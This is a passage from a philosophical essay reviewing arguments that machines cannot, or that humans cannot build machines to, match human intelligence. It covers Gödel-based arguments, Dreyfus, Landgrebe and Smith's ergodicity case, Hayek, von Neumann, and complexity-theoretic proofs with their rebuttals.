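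Lucas knew about the gap and admitted that there is no absolute proof of a machine's consistency. Putnam had suggested to him that humans might be inconsistent machines, in which case Gödel's theorem would not apply to them. Lucas replied that people's contradictions are mistakes, like the occasional malfunction of a machine. An inconsistent formal system proves every statement, whereas people refuse to assert most statements and withdraw one side of a contradiction when they notice it. He added that people can resolve to be consistent and not tolerate contradictions.

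Careful thinkers do try to remove contradictions from their reasoning, but this doesn't show that none remain. Lucas's own example is the common-sense theory of sets, which seemed obviously right until it turned out to be inconsistent. Even if human reasoning is consistent, a person would have to know that a particular system F captures it before concluding that F is consistent. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that, for all anyone knows, he might be a Turing machine but be unable to find out which one.

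Gödel was more cautious than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture he concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are problems about whole-number equations that no human could ever solve. He believed the mind surpasses machines, because he thought human reason would be irrational if it led people to ask questions they could not answer. But he acknowledged that his theorems are compatible with both possibilities.

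### Penrose's version

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose argued that if a formal system F captured human mathematical reasoning, people could check F piece by piece, because they would recognise each axiom as true and each rule as valid. Chalmers replies that F might simulate a whole brain, taking in a statement and eventually outputting "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the program, and nobody could tell by looking that they were valid.

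Penrose had another argument, which doesn't require anyone to inspect F. Suppose a mathematician considers the hypothesis that F captures all her methods of proof:

1. She trusts her methods, so if the hypothesis is true, F is sound, meaning that it proves only truths.
2. Let F′ be F with the added statement "I am F". If the hypothesis is true, F′ is sound as well.
3. The Gödel statement of F′ is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it.
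4. But she has just worked out that it is true, using only her own methods and the hypothesis, which is all that F′ contains.
5. This is a contradiction, so F does not capture her methods. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

Chalmers considers this much better than Lucas's argument, but traces the contradiction to the assumption that she knows her own methods are sound. He shows that such self-knowledge leads to a contradiction even if she isn't a machine. If she believes a sentence that means "I do not believe this sentence", she can work out that her beliefs contradict each other. So if her beliefs are consistent, she doesn't believe the sentence, and it is true. But if she is also certain that her beliefs are consistent, she can conclude that the sentence is true. She then believes it and has contradicted herself. An immaterial soul with the same certainty would also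 contradict itself, so the contradiction doesn't show that she isn't a program.

Penrose (1996) replied that the contradiction arises only if her certainty covers every kind of statement. His own argument needs soundness only for statements that a given computation never stops, and the sentence about belief isn't one of those. He described an imaginary reasoner that asserts that a computation never stops exactly when this is true, and pointed out that it can trust itself without contradiction.

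That answers Chalmers's derivation, but the imaginary reasoner is reliable only because Penrose stipulated it. His mathematician is also an idealised person whose accepted methods never lead her to a false statement of this kind. Real mathematicians publish faulty proofs, and a machine that replaced them would only have to do as well as they do. Turing said in a 1947 lecture, quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*, that a machine that people expect to be infallible cannot also be intelligent. Lucas would answer that a fallible machine that corrects its errors still has a Gödel statement, but this puts the machine at a disadvantage only if someone can show that a fallible, self-correcting mathematician doesn't have one.

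Even a successful argument would rule out only programs, and engineers might still, as Chalmers replies, build the brain's non-algorithmic processes into a machine. Lucas came close to agreeing. Turing had compared minds to nuclear piles, in which little happens below a critical size and a great deal happens above it. Lucas allowed that a sufficiently complicated artefact might likewise become unpredictable, even in principle, and get the Gödel question right. He would then no longer call it a machine, and would say that its builders had created a mind out of "valves and relays". Turing (1950) wanted the word "machine" to include those that engineers had made by experiment and could not satisfactorily describe. The choice of word makes no difference to someone who wants theorems proved. Ordinary digital computers are machines in Lucas's sense, however complicated their programs are, so his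 concession applies only if engineers can build something else.

### Dreyfus on skill and relevance

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that most human activity, unlike activities such as proving theorems, does not closely follow explicit rules. Most AI researchers at the time used symbols to represent things and their relations, and wrote rules for manipulating those symbols. Dreyfus thought this approach could never reproduce people's ordinary skills or their sense of what is relevant.

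Dreyfus saw the rules for a skill as aids for beginners that experts leave behind. Someone learning to drive may follow a rule about the speed at which to change gear. An experienced driver goes by the sound of the engine and the feel of the slope, and she usually can't state a rule that covers everything she does. Rules also need interpreting. A driver told to "keep a safe distance" must still judge what distance is safe on a wet road, and an extra rule about wet roads wouldn't cover sleet.

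Rules for deciding what is relevant are just as hard to write. A nurse who walks into a room notices that the patient hasn't touched his dinner and ignores the curtains. A programmer could add a rule that curtains don't matter, but they do matter if the patient is tangled in them. Every exception requires more rules, and a program with a million facts needs a way to find the few relevant ones without checking them all. According to Dreyfus, people can do this because they have bodies, needs and a shared way of life, so some features of a situation already stand out to them.

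He was largely right about hand-written programs, which did well on closed problems such as algebra, where the programmer can list everything relevant beforehand, but badly on open ones such as conversation. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write common sense down by hand. After decades of work and millions of entries, it had not given a computer the common sense of an ordinary person.

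The criticism has much less force against machine learning. Chalmers notes that Dreyfus accepted the brain might be a mechanical system whose processes work below the level of symbols, like those of a neural network. In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that no translation program could work out that "pen" means a child's enclosure in "the box was in the pen", because that requires knowing how big boxes and pens are. Language models now usually interpret such sentences correctly, although nobody programmed the sizes of objects into them.

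But learning doesn't solve the problem of relevance. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued in 1988 that the same examples support many different generalisations, and that a network might need much of the brain's structure to choose the ones people would choose. If most of the pneumonia X-rays in a training set come from one hospital, whose equipment prints a small mark in the corner, a network may learn to look for the mark. This works until another hospital starts using the network. More varied examples would correct the problem, but only if the builders realise that they need them. Training on vast amounts of human writing helps, because people mostly write about what matters to them. It helps less with changing gear, since people rarely put into words what they hear and feel while doing it.

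### Why Landgrebe and Smith think nobody can model a human

Dreyfus objected mainly to hand-written rules. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) also object to learned models. The paper defends their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, published in 2022 and revised in 2025. They argue that much of human intelligence is practical and unconscious, and could never supply suitable training data.

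Engineers can collect data on a skill even when people perform it unconsciously. A driver who can't describe how she changes gear still moves her hands and feet, and instruments can record those movements and the engine's speed. A machine can also practise and learn from the results. Engineers may still never collect enough data for every skill.

Landgrebe and Smith's main argument is more general. They are materialists, so they don't claim that the mind involves anything non-physical. They reason that computers can only execute algorithms, that algorithms implement mathematical models, and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a complex system such as a human being. They define a complex system as one that not only has many parts but also evolves, behaves differently in different contexts, is out of equilibrium with its surroundings, and has no fixed range of possible states. They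 conclude that artificial general intelligence is impossible, however fast computers become.

They use ergodicity to make the argument precise. In a system that moves from state to state according to some rule, a set of states is invariant if the system never enters or leaves it. The system is ergodic if every invariant set has a probability of either 0 or 1, which means that its states can't be divided into two regions that both have positive probability and that the system never crosses between. The mathematician George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that in an ergodic system the average of a quantity over time, along almost any single course of events, equals its average over all possible states. A process is non-ergodic for some quantity X if this fails, either because the average over time never settles or because it can settle on a value other than the expected value E[X]. What an observer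 sees then depends on where the process started and what has happened since.

Landgrebe and Smith use an example from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble in which each round multiplies the player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The expected factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so the average wealth of all possible players grows by 5% a round. But someone who plays for a long time wins about half the rounds, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical factor per round is therefore √0.9, or about 0.949, a loss of about 5%. After 100 rounds, an initial £100 has become about £13,000 on average, because a few players win enormous amounts, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has only about 52 pence.

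### From non-ergodic processes to machine learning

The argument then turns to how machines learn. Let f be a learning system that turns an input x into an output. Its builders adjust f to make its average error on n training examples small. This average is the empirical risk:

R̂ₙ(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the correct answer for the input xᵢ, and the loss ℓ measures how far the system's output is from it. The system's practical value depends on the true risk, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], which is the expected error on the cases it will meet in use. The empirical risk is a reliable guide to the true risk only if the training examples and the later cases come from the same probability distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic, so the later cases will always include something absent from the training distribution. If they are right,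 good results in training do not guarantee good performance in use.

However, non-ergodicity does not imply a shift between training and use, or vice versa. If someone draws a coin from a bag containing one two-headed coin and one two-tailed coin, then tosses it forever, the share of heads over time will be either 1 or 0. The average over both possible draws is ½, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet a system trained on many such sequences could predict every toss after the first, and the distribution would be the same in training and use. Throws of a fair die and throws of a loaded die are both ergodic, but training a system on the fair die and using it on the loaded one would create a shift.

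Peters's gamble is also easy to model, since a few lines of code can simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the gamble does not generalise to real complex systems, which they think cannot be modelled as having recurrent patterns. This claim about the world doesn't follow from the definition of ergodicity. Illnesses, traffic and conversations have many recurrent patterns, even though they are also full of surprises.

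Non-ergodicity is a problem when there is only one course of events to learn from. Economic history, for example, has happened only once, and it may be a poor guide to what else could have happened. This is a good reason to distrust market forecasts that span decades, whether a machine or an economist makes them.

A system can also succeed without a guarantee that it will. A program that has learned the method of long multiplication will correctly multiply numbers larger than any in its training examples. Most long sentences are new, and language models handle them all the time, although Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will be unable to cope with sequences of words that are absent from their training material. Their own paper reports that leading models initially scored about 23% on a programming test designed to keep its material out of training data. That was far below the models'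 scores on an older public test with easier tasks, but a system that could handle only what it had already seen would have scored close to zero.

The first edition of their book also claimed that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network whose responses would suit any given conversation as a whole. The computer scientist William Rapaport reviewed that edition in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), a few months after the release of ChatGPT. He says that ChatGPT arguably does produce such responses, although he denies that it understands them.

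### Their objections to arguments from theory

Landgrebe and Smith reply to two theoretical arguments that human abilities can be programmed. One rests on the theorem that a neural network with a single, large enough hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain to any desired accuracy. They accept the theorem but point out that it doesn't show that training will find the right network. It also assumes a fixed function on a fixed domain, and they doubt that intelligent behaviour is such a function. Their first objection is clearly right, so only actual training can show what a network will learn.

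The other argument uses the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle to infer that a computer could simulate a brain. They have three objections:

- The principle is unproven, and modern physics provides only incomplete models of nature, which are suitable mainly for artificial or idealised settings.
- The argument assumes that someone already has the equations for the brain and its starting state. That would mean specifying the state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, together with the environment with which the brain exchanges energy and information.
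- Even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of a non-ergodic process. It would not be a model that predicts an open environment.

The objection about equations and starting states is serious for anyone who wants to simulate a brain particle by particle, but it concerns only what people can find out. Landgrebe and Smith say that the relevant models are unobtainable in practice, and that this claim is compatible with simulation being possible in principle. So although they call AGI impossible, this objection challenges the claim that people can build it and leaves open whether it is possible in principle.

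The objection about prediction is based on a stricter standard than nursing requires. A simulated nurse would be doing the mental part of the original nurse's work if it responded to patients as she would. It wouldn't need to predict an open environment, which she can't do either.

### Acting well without a complete model

People manage in a world that nobody can fully model. Landgrebe and Smith accept this and even define intelligence by it. They say the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". If so, acting well in a complex environment doesn't require a mathematical model of that environment, because the brain doesn't have one.

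They could reply that a brain isn't a computer. On their view, a computer can only run models, so it would need a model of whatever the brain does, and the brain is a complex system. But a machine doesn't need to reproduce everything the brain does to respond as well as a person. The book describes turbulence as one of the simplest complex systems, and says that nobody can model it well enough to compute its flows. Autopilots nevertheless hold aircraft on course through ordinary turbulence. They measure how far the aircraft has strayed, correct for it, and measure again, so they never have to calculate the motion of the air far ahead. The book also objects that an approximate model of a complex system drifts exponentially away from reality, but a machine that keeps checking its surroundings can correct the drift in the same way before it grows large.

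Rapaport argues more generally that all models are partial, including the ones in people's heads. A hot-air balloonist doesn't need to know where each gas atom is, and would only be distracted by knowing. Landgrebe and Smith demand that self-driving cars have the reliability that only mathematical proof can provide. Since people don't drive that reliably, Rapaport thinks self-driving cars and human drivers should be compared by their total number of serious accidents. He likens Landgrebe and Smith to someone who says that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough.

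These replies don't show that partial models will be good enough for every activity. An autopilot has a clear target and instruments that measure its error, whereas a nurse comforting a family has neither. Human responses to new situations also depend on more preparation than Landgrebe and Smith suggest. A nurse who handles an unfamiliar emergency well has usually had years of training, as well as a childhood among other people. Engineers would have to find out how much of that background a machine needs, and they can't learn this from the mathematics of ergodicity.

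### What kind of impossibility they have shown

Rapaport mainly criticises Landgrebe and Smith's use of the word "cannot". The statement that complex systems cannot be modelled may mean that nobody currently knows how to model them, or that no method could ever exist. Landgrebe and Smith claim to show that no method could exist. To illustrate this kind of impossibility, they cite the proof that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. That proof derives a contradiction from the assumption that such an algorithm exists. Rapaport finds no comparable proof in their book, only a long survey of existing methods and their shortcomings. He adds that a complex-systems textbook they cite takes the opposite view and describes such systems as algorithmic.

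The book considers whether someone might invent new mathematics for the purpose. It argues that this would have to be a more far-reaching discovery than calculus, and cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled it out. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus, yet their descendants invented it, and that two great physicists can be wrong about what later mathematicians will do.

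In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith state the remaining premise openly. They do not think the human mind can create mathematics that models complex systems as wholes, either alone or with the help of human-made learning algorithms. This limit, if real, would apply to the people who would build the machines. Rapaport had already complained that the book assumes such a limit on human intellect without arguing for it.

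## Whether human minds are too limited to build such machines

Landgrebe and Smith argue that the builders have limits, and so do other writers. These others accept, at least for the sake of argument, that a machine could do whatever people do, but they doubt for different reasons that people can build one.

### Whether a brain can understand a brain

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a well-known argument of this kind in *The Sensory Order* (1952). He thought of the mind as an apparatus that classifies signals by responding to some in the same way and to others differently. In his view, explaining something means classifying it in enough respects to have a model of it. He argued that a classifying apparatus must be more complex than the things it classifies, because it needs a separate response for every way in which they can differ. He concluded that a human brain can explain only things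 simpler than itself, and so will never fully explain a human brain.

He compared this to a calculating machine that cannot display the number of calculations it can do. For example, a calculator with a three-digit display can show the results of 500,500 different additions of whole numbers, but 500,500 has too many digits for it to display.

A shorter version of the argument, attributed to the physicist Emerson Pugh, is that if the human brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. This depends on the unsupported assumption that as brains become more complex, their ability to understand never catches up with their complexity. A worm with 302 neurons understands nothing about neurons, while people understand a good deal about the worm, so the ability to understand grew much faster than the number of neurons somewhere between worms and people.

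The reason Hayek gives is partly right. A device that needs a different state for each state of an object must have at least as many states as the object. A brain therefore cannot keep a complete running record of itself, because the record would take up the whole brain. But understanding how something works rarely requires such a record. A memory chip with a billion cells has 2^1,000,000,000 possible states, but an engineer can create it by designing one cell and a rule for repeating it, without considering each state.

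Hayek thought people could explain the principle on which the brain works, but not why a particular brain does what it does at a particular moment. Someone building such a machine may need only the principle.

The argument is also about a single brain, whereas engineers work in groups. Probably no one person knows how to make every part of an airliner. Hayek himself made a similar point about economics in 1945, when he argued that prices let people use knowledge that no single mind possesses. Dividing up the work has limits, though. Engine designers and wing designers can work separately because they need to agree on only a few things, such as weight, mountings and fuel lines. If the brain doesn't divide into parts that neatly, thousands of specialists could each understand a piece without anyone being able to put the pieces together.

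### Machines that contain their own description

Hayek's principle resembles a common intuition that whatever makes a thing must be more complex than the thing it makes. The mathematician John von Neumann examined this intuition in lectures in the late 1940s. Factory machines seem to confirm it, since a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it turns out. Living things don't, because they make copies of themselves and have had descendants more complicated than they were. Von Neumann worked out how a machine could do the same. It has three components:

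1. A constructor builds any machine whose description it reads from a tape.
2. A copier duplicates any tape.
3. A controller runs the constructor on a tape, then runs the copier on the same tape and puts the copy into the new machine.

If the tape describes these three components, the machine builds a copy of itself, including the tape. Von Neumann had the machine use the tape twice, once as instructions to follow and once as a string of marks to copy. Because the machine copies the tape directly, the tape doesn't need to include a description of itself, which would in turn need its own description, and so on forever. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in both ways.

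Programmers use the same trick to write programs that print their own text. Here is an English version: Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who follows this instruction will write out an exact copy of it.

If the tape describes the three components plus some additional machine, the offspring is more complicated than its parent, which disproves the general rule that nothing can make anything more complex than itself. Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain threshold of complexity can make only things simpler than themselves, while machines above it can make things as complex as themselves or more so.

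Von Neumann's machine builds whatever its tape describes, but someone or something has to supply the description, and the machine doesn't show that people can. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov measured the complexity of a text by the length of the shortest program that prints it. By this measure, the old intuition that a machine can't make anything more complex than itself is partly true. A program that runs without input can never print a text more complex than the program is long, because it is itself one of the programs that print that text. But the limit disappears if the program can take in information. A few lines of code that record a million coin tosses will almost certainly produce a text that no program much shorter than a million digits could print. People also take in information, by reading, measuring and experimenting, so the complexity of what they make doesn't all have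 to come from their own heads.

The description can also be much shorter than a full specification of the finished product. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or roughly 0.8 gigabytes of data. A brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and listing which of its 86 billion neurons each connection leads to would take about 460,000 gigabytes, so the genome can't contain such a list. Instead, it guides the brain's growth, and experience further shapes the connections. Someone building a machine as complex as a brain might likewise need to specify only how it should develop.

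Hayek's conclusion holds only as a limit on self-prediction. If a machine reads a prediction of its next move and then does the opposite, the prediction will be wrong, even if the machine made it from a full description of its own parts. But people don't need to predict everything a machine will do in order to build it, any more than parents need to predict everything their child will do.

### Problems that human minds may be unable to solve

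Cognitive closure means that a mind's make-up permanently prevents it from grasping the solution to some problem. The linguist Noam Chomsky illustrates this with rats. A rat can learn many mazes, but not one in which it has to turn right at every prime-numbered junction, because it can't form the concept of a prime number. Chomsky thinks human minds have limits too, since they are also products of biology. In the 1970s he distinguished between problems, which people have some idea how to approach, and mysteries, which remain as obscure as when people first asked about them and may be permanently out of reach. His main example of a mystery is how people choose what to do and say.

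In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that people cannot work out how the brain produces consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain does it, but people can look for that property only through introspection or by studying the brain. Introspection makes them aware of their experiences but not of their neurons, and when they examine a brain, they find cells and electrical currents but no experiences. McGinn thinks that neither method can ever give people the concept that connects the brain to consciousness.

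The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with animals. A monkey can't understand the answer to a question about electrons, but it can't understand the question either, so it isn't puzzled. People do understand questions about consciousness and free will, or at least seem to. Dennett added that anyone who knows a language can understand an unlimited number of sentences, so people should be able to read any solution that can be written in short, grammatical sentences.

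That makes closure less likely but doesn't rule it out. People may be able to ask a question without being able to answer it, and a reader can understand every sentence of a long proof without seeing why the proof works. The solution might also need concepts that nobody can explain in terms people already have. But the fact that a problem has gone unsolved for centuries is weak evidence that it always will, since people didn't know what made the sun shine until the twentieth century.

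McGinn claims that humans cannot understand how brain processes produce conscious experience. Even if he is right, this matters little for building capable machines, because a machine can replace a translator or a roofer without being conscious. It would matter for activities whose purpose requires a conscious being. If a patient wanted comfort from something that really felt concern, engineers wouldn't know how to build such a machine on purpose, and couldn't tell whether they had done so by accident.

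Chomsky's example, how people decide what to say, is a stronger reason to doubt that such machines can be built, because it concerns behaviour. But language models hold conversations even though their builders haven't solved this mystery, so solving it isn't necessary for building a machine that converses. Chomsky denies that these models explain human language, and he could be right, but that wouldn't change what the models can do.

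### Whether human design ability stops just short

Chalmers considers the possibility that the human capacity to create intelligence might run out exactly at human level, a limit unrelated to understanding. This would be one way to resist the argument that human-level AI leads to something better, but he finds it rather implausible. If the limit were slightly lower, people wouldn't be able to create human-level AI at all.

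A limit on how intelligent a machine humans can build would fall near human intelligence only by coincidence, unless something connected the two. A rule that no designer can build its own equal would connect them, but von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine shows that this rule does not hold for machines in general.

Human limits might also carry over to machines through training by imitation. A system that learns only to reproduce what people do is trained to match human performance and gets no feedback on how to exceed it. However, engineers can use other training methods. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned Go and chess in 2017 by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and became much better than the best human players.

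Human judgment could also set a limit near human level. Builders improve a machine by testing it, and they can't select for a quality they can't recognise. If the best judges can't tell superb advice from good advice, they can't reward a machine for giving superb advice. This matters most for activities such as advising people or raising children, and much less when checking a result is easier than producing it. For example, people can check a finished sudoku that they could never have solved.

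Chalmers's doubt about the coincidence applies only to a limit close to human level. Anyone who denies that people can build a human-level machine can put the limit well below that level without assuming a coincidence. The limit must still be above everything people have already built, so every new ability that engineers give to machines narrows the range in which it could lie. Chalmers argues that small gains in ability lead to large gains in what people can design, citing the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person, which he says was the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. By the same reasoning, a species slightly less able than humans might never have built a computer, and humans might be slightly short of what some other invention requires.

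But people's ability to design machines can grow. Engineers once drew computer chip layouts by hand, and now use software running on earlier chips to lay out billions of transistors. Chalmers adds that people might one day improve their own brains with drugs, surgery, genetic changes or implants. He also points out that people might not have to build a human-level system themselves, because a far less intelligent one would be enough if it could improve itself or design better successors. One theoretical example is the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites its own code when it can prove that the change would be an improvement. Nobody had implemented one when Chalmers was writing, and he saw large practical obstacles. He also thought it was not obvious that anything less intelligent than a human could start such a process.

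### Whether learning human behaviour takes too long

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved that nobody can feasibly create a human-like mind by machine learning. They accept that thinking is a form of computation and that a machine with such a mind is possible in principle. Their proof concerns the amount of computing needed to find the right program, so it would apply to any engineer, however intelligent.

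Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, the size of the input. An algorithm that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps for an input of size 100. One that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take a computer doing a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years.

NP is a large class of problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. Drawing up a school timetable is a typical example, since anyone can quickly check a finished timetable for clashes. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would provide a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. This assumption, written as P ≠ NP, has not been proved.

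Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer called Dr Ingenia, who collects examples of how people behave in different situations. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of up to n binary digits, with a behaviour b. The examples come from a probability distribution D. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation s. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the chance that a random guess looks human. If two out of eight behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The program has to beat that rate by a margin ε(n), where n is the length of the situation. The margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. With a margin of 1/n² and situations of 100 digits, a success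 rate of 25.01% would be enough.

Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning. They make it easy in other ways too. Ingenia's data contain no errors, she may use any learning method anyone ever invents, and she needs only a small chance of success. She also knows a suitable program exists.

The proof links her task to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 to be intractable. In that problem, someone receives strings of n digits, each labelled 0 or 1. They also receive a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program no longer than k predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. They have to work out which. The proof then runs as follows:

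1. Suppose Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the strings as if they were situations, and the labels as if they were human behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on new strings. Repeat the whole process several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program does noticeably better than chance, conclude that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, conclude that none does.
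5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly and with high probability. Since that problem is intractable, Ingenia's fast method cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one complete capacity such as language, and they call existing systems "decoys". They also argue that building the mind piece by piece would not get around the problem. If engineers could quickly make all the pieces and quickly put them together, they would have a fast method for building the whole, which the theorem rules out.

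### The distribution in the proof

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Guerzhoy objects to step 2. The proof requires a method that works for every distribution a computer can efficiently sample from, but Ingenia's method only has to learn human behaviour, which is at most one of these. There is therefore no reason to expect it to work on the strings and labels of Perfect-vs-Chance, and if it fails on them, the contradiction disappears.

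Guerzhoy says that with that requirement, the theorem means only that no method can learn everything an efficient program could do, which computer scientists have known for decades. Cryptographers rely on this limit when they design functions whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. Human behaviour is much more regular than those outputs. For example, chess players nearly always make legal moves.

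He replaces human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by what they depict. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to label these photographs is intractable, although a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

People make a similar mistake about other hard problems. The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether a list of conditions on true-or-false variables can all hold at once. SAT is NP-hard, but that doesn't make every list hard. If each condition involves at most two variables, a fast algorithm always works. To show that human behaviour is hard to learn, someone would have to describe its structure mathematically and prove that behaviour with this structure is hard to learn.

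Van Rooij and colleagues consider only distributions that a computer can sample from efficiently, but Guerzhoy replies that a great many of these look nothing like human behaviour. He also considers a possible repair to their argument. People can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, including encryption, so some human behaviour might be as hard to learn as the hardest functions. But if the data include the intermediate steps, learning may be much easier. Without those steps, the task may be hard for the uninteresting reason that nobody could learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key. Programs may also already exist for nearly all the algorithms that people actually carry out.

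Children can learn to behave like people from a limited number of examples because their brains start with a structure that suits the task. In LeCun's thought experiment, a child with a scrambled optic nerve would fail because that structure no longer fits the data. Researchers call the built-in tendencies that make a learner better at some tasks its inductive biases. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find the right biases for a human-like machine, but says that nobody has proved this.

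Existing systems are also evidence against the argument of van Rooij and colleagues, who say that these systems fail to meet even the low standard in the theorem. A person might write only a tiny fraction of the strings of characters that could follow the first half of a letter to a landlord, yet a language model nearly always produces one from that fraction. Van Rooij and colleagues reply to such examples that the resemblance disappears under rigorous testing. Such tests do find differences, but a system can differ from people in many ways and still do far better than chance. The theorem is about what happens as situations become ever longer, so success at one length doesn't refute it, but for the same reason it doesn't show that engineers will fail at the lengths that occur in human life.

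A later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), adds an argument from the existence of people. Physical processes on Earth have already produced organisms that use language. Anyone who believes that everything is physical, and that no physical process can feasibly produce such organisms if P ≠ NP, must conclude either that P = NP or that something exponentially unlikely happened here. Guerzhoy considers it more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP. But a third possibility follows from his own objection. Physical processes only had to produce one kind of organism, not solve every case of a general problem, and a single case can be easy even when the general problem is NP-hard.

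Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is tractable. Even if it is intractable, people might still be able to build machines that do human work. An engineer who scans a brain has information that Ingenia lacks, and a program that improves by trial and error isn't designed to copy human behaviour. A chess program can replace a human opponent even if its moves look nothing like a person's, and a payroll program should not reproduce a clerk's mistakes.

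### Making and understanding

The theorem is about finding a program, so it would matter even to builders who didn't care how the program worked. Hayek and McGinn instead describe limits on what people can explain. Those limits prevent people from building such a machine only if people can't make what they don't understand.

People often make things using processes they don't understand. Bakers used yeast for thousands of years before Louis Pasteur showed in the 1850s that living cells cause fermentation. A baker could judge a batch by whether the dough rose, and keep some of it for the next one. But bakers didn't make the yeast. They found an organism that already did the difficult part, and nobody could have designed one without knowing a great deal about cells. To build a capable machine without understanding it, engineers would also need a process that did the difficult part for them.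 Machine learning may be such a process, since it can produce programs that nobody knows how to write.

Van Rooij and colleagues reject a related idea, which they call makeism, that building a mind would be enough to explain it. They point out that several different algorithms can sort the same list, so no one can tell from the sorted list which one produced it. Similarly, a machine could behave like a person but work quite differently. This is a problem for psychologists, but engineers can use any method that does the job, as long as they have some way to tell that it does. A baker can judge dough within a few hours, but someone testing a machine that raises children might have to wait twenty years.

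## Human evolution and the ability to build complex systems

Biology gives another reason to doubt that people can build machines that do everything humans do. Natural selection spreads traits that help their bearers survive and have children. For most of their history, humans lived by foraging in small groups, so selection favoured whatever helped them find food, get along with each other and raise children. It never favoured people for designing computers or minds. Whatever skill people have at designing and making complex artefacts with many interacting parts must therefore be mostly a by-product of abilities that evolved for something else. That skill may not be good enough for a task as hard as building an intelligent machine.

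John Tooby, one of the founders of evolutionary psychology, similarly describes the brain in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015) as a bundle of programs that evolved for specific purposes in specific surroundings. In his account, the programs lasted only if they led people to behave in ways that left descendants. They never had to solve every problem that someone might give a computer. Most people can recognise hundreds of faces at a glance, for example, but have trouble remembering a ten-digit number for a minute.

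The argument is right if it means only that nothing guarantees people will succeed in building such machines. To conclude that they probably can't, one would also need evidence that abilities rarely extend so far beyond the purposes they evolved for.

### Wallace's puzzle

Biologists have wondered since the nineteenth century why people can do things that never helped their ancestors. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, raised the problem in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870). He reasoned that selection improves an organ only as far as its owner needs to survive, and can't prepare it for future uses. Yet the few prehistoric skulls then known were about as large as modern ones. Human brains were apparently capable of geometry and arithmetic thousands of years before people did either, at a time when such abilities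 "could have been of no possible use". Wallace thought prehistoric people should have needed a brain only slightly larger than a gorilla's, and he inferred that a superior intelligence had guided human evolution, much as a farmer breeds cattle.

Even before he read an earlier version of the argument, Darwin wrote in his letter *To A. R. Wallace* of March 1869 that he hoped Wallace had not "murdered too completely your own & my child", meaning their theory. He answered publicly in *The Descent of Man* (1871), arguing that intelligence had always been useful. Foragers had invented weapons, traps and canoes and learned to make fire, which had helped them spread more widely than any other complex animal. They owed these inventions to observation, memory, curiosity, imagination and reason, so Darwin could not see why selection should have stopped at a brain a little better than an ape's.

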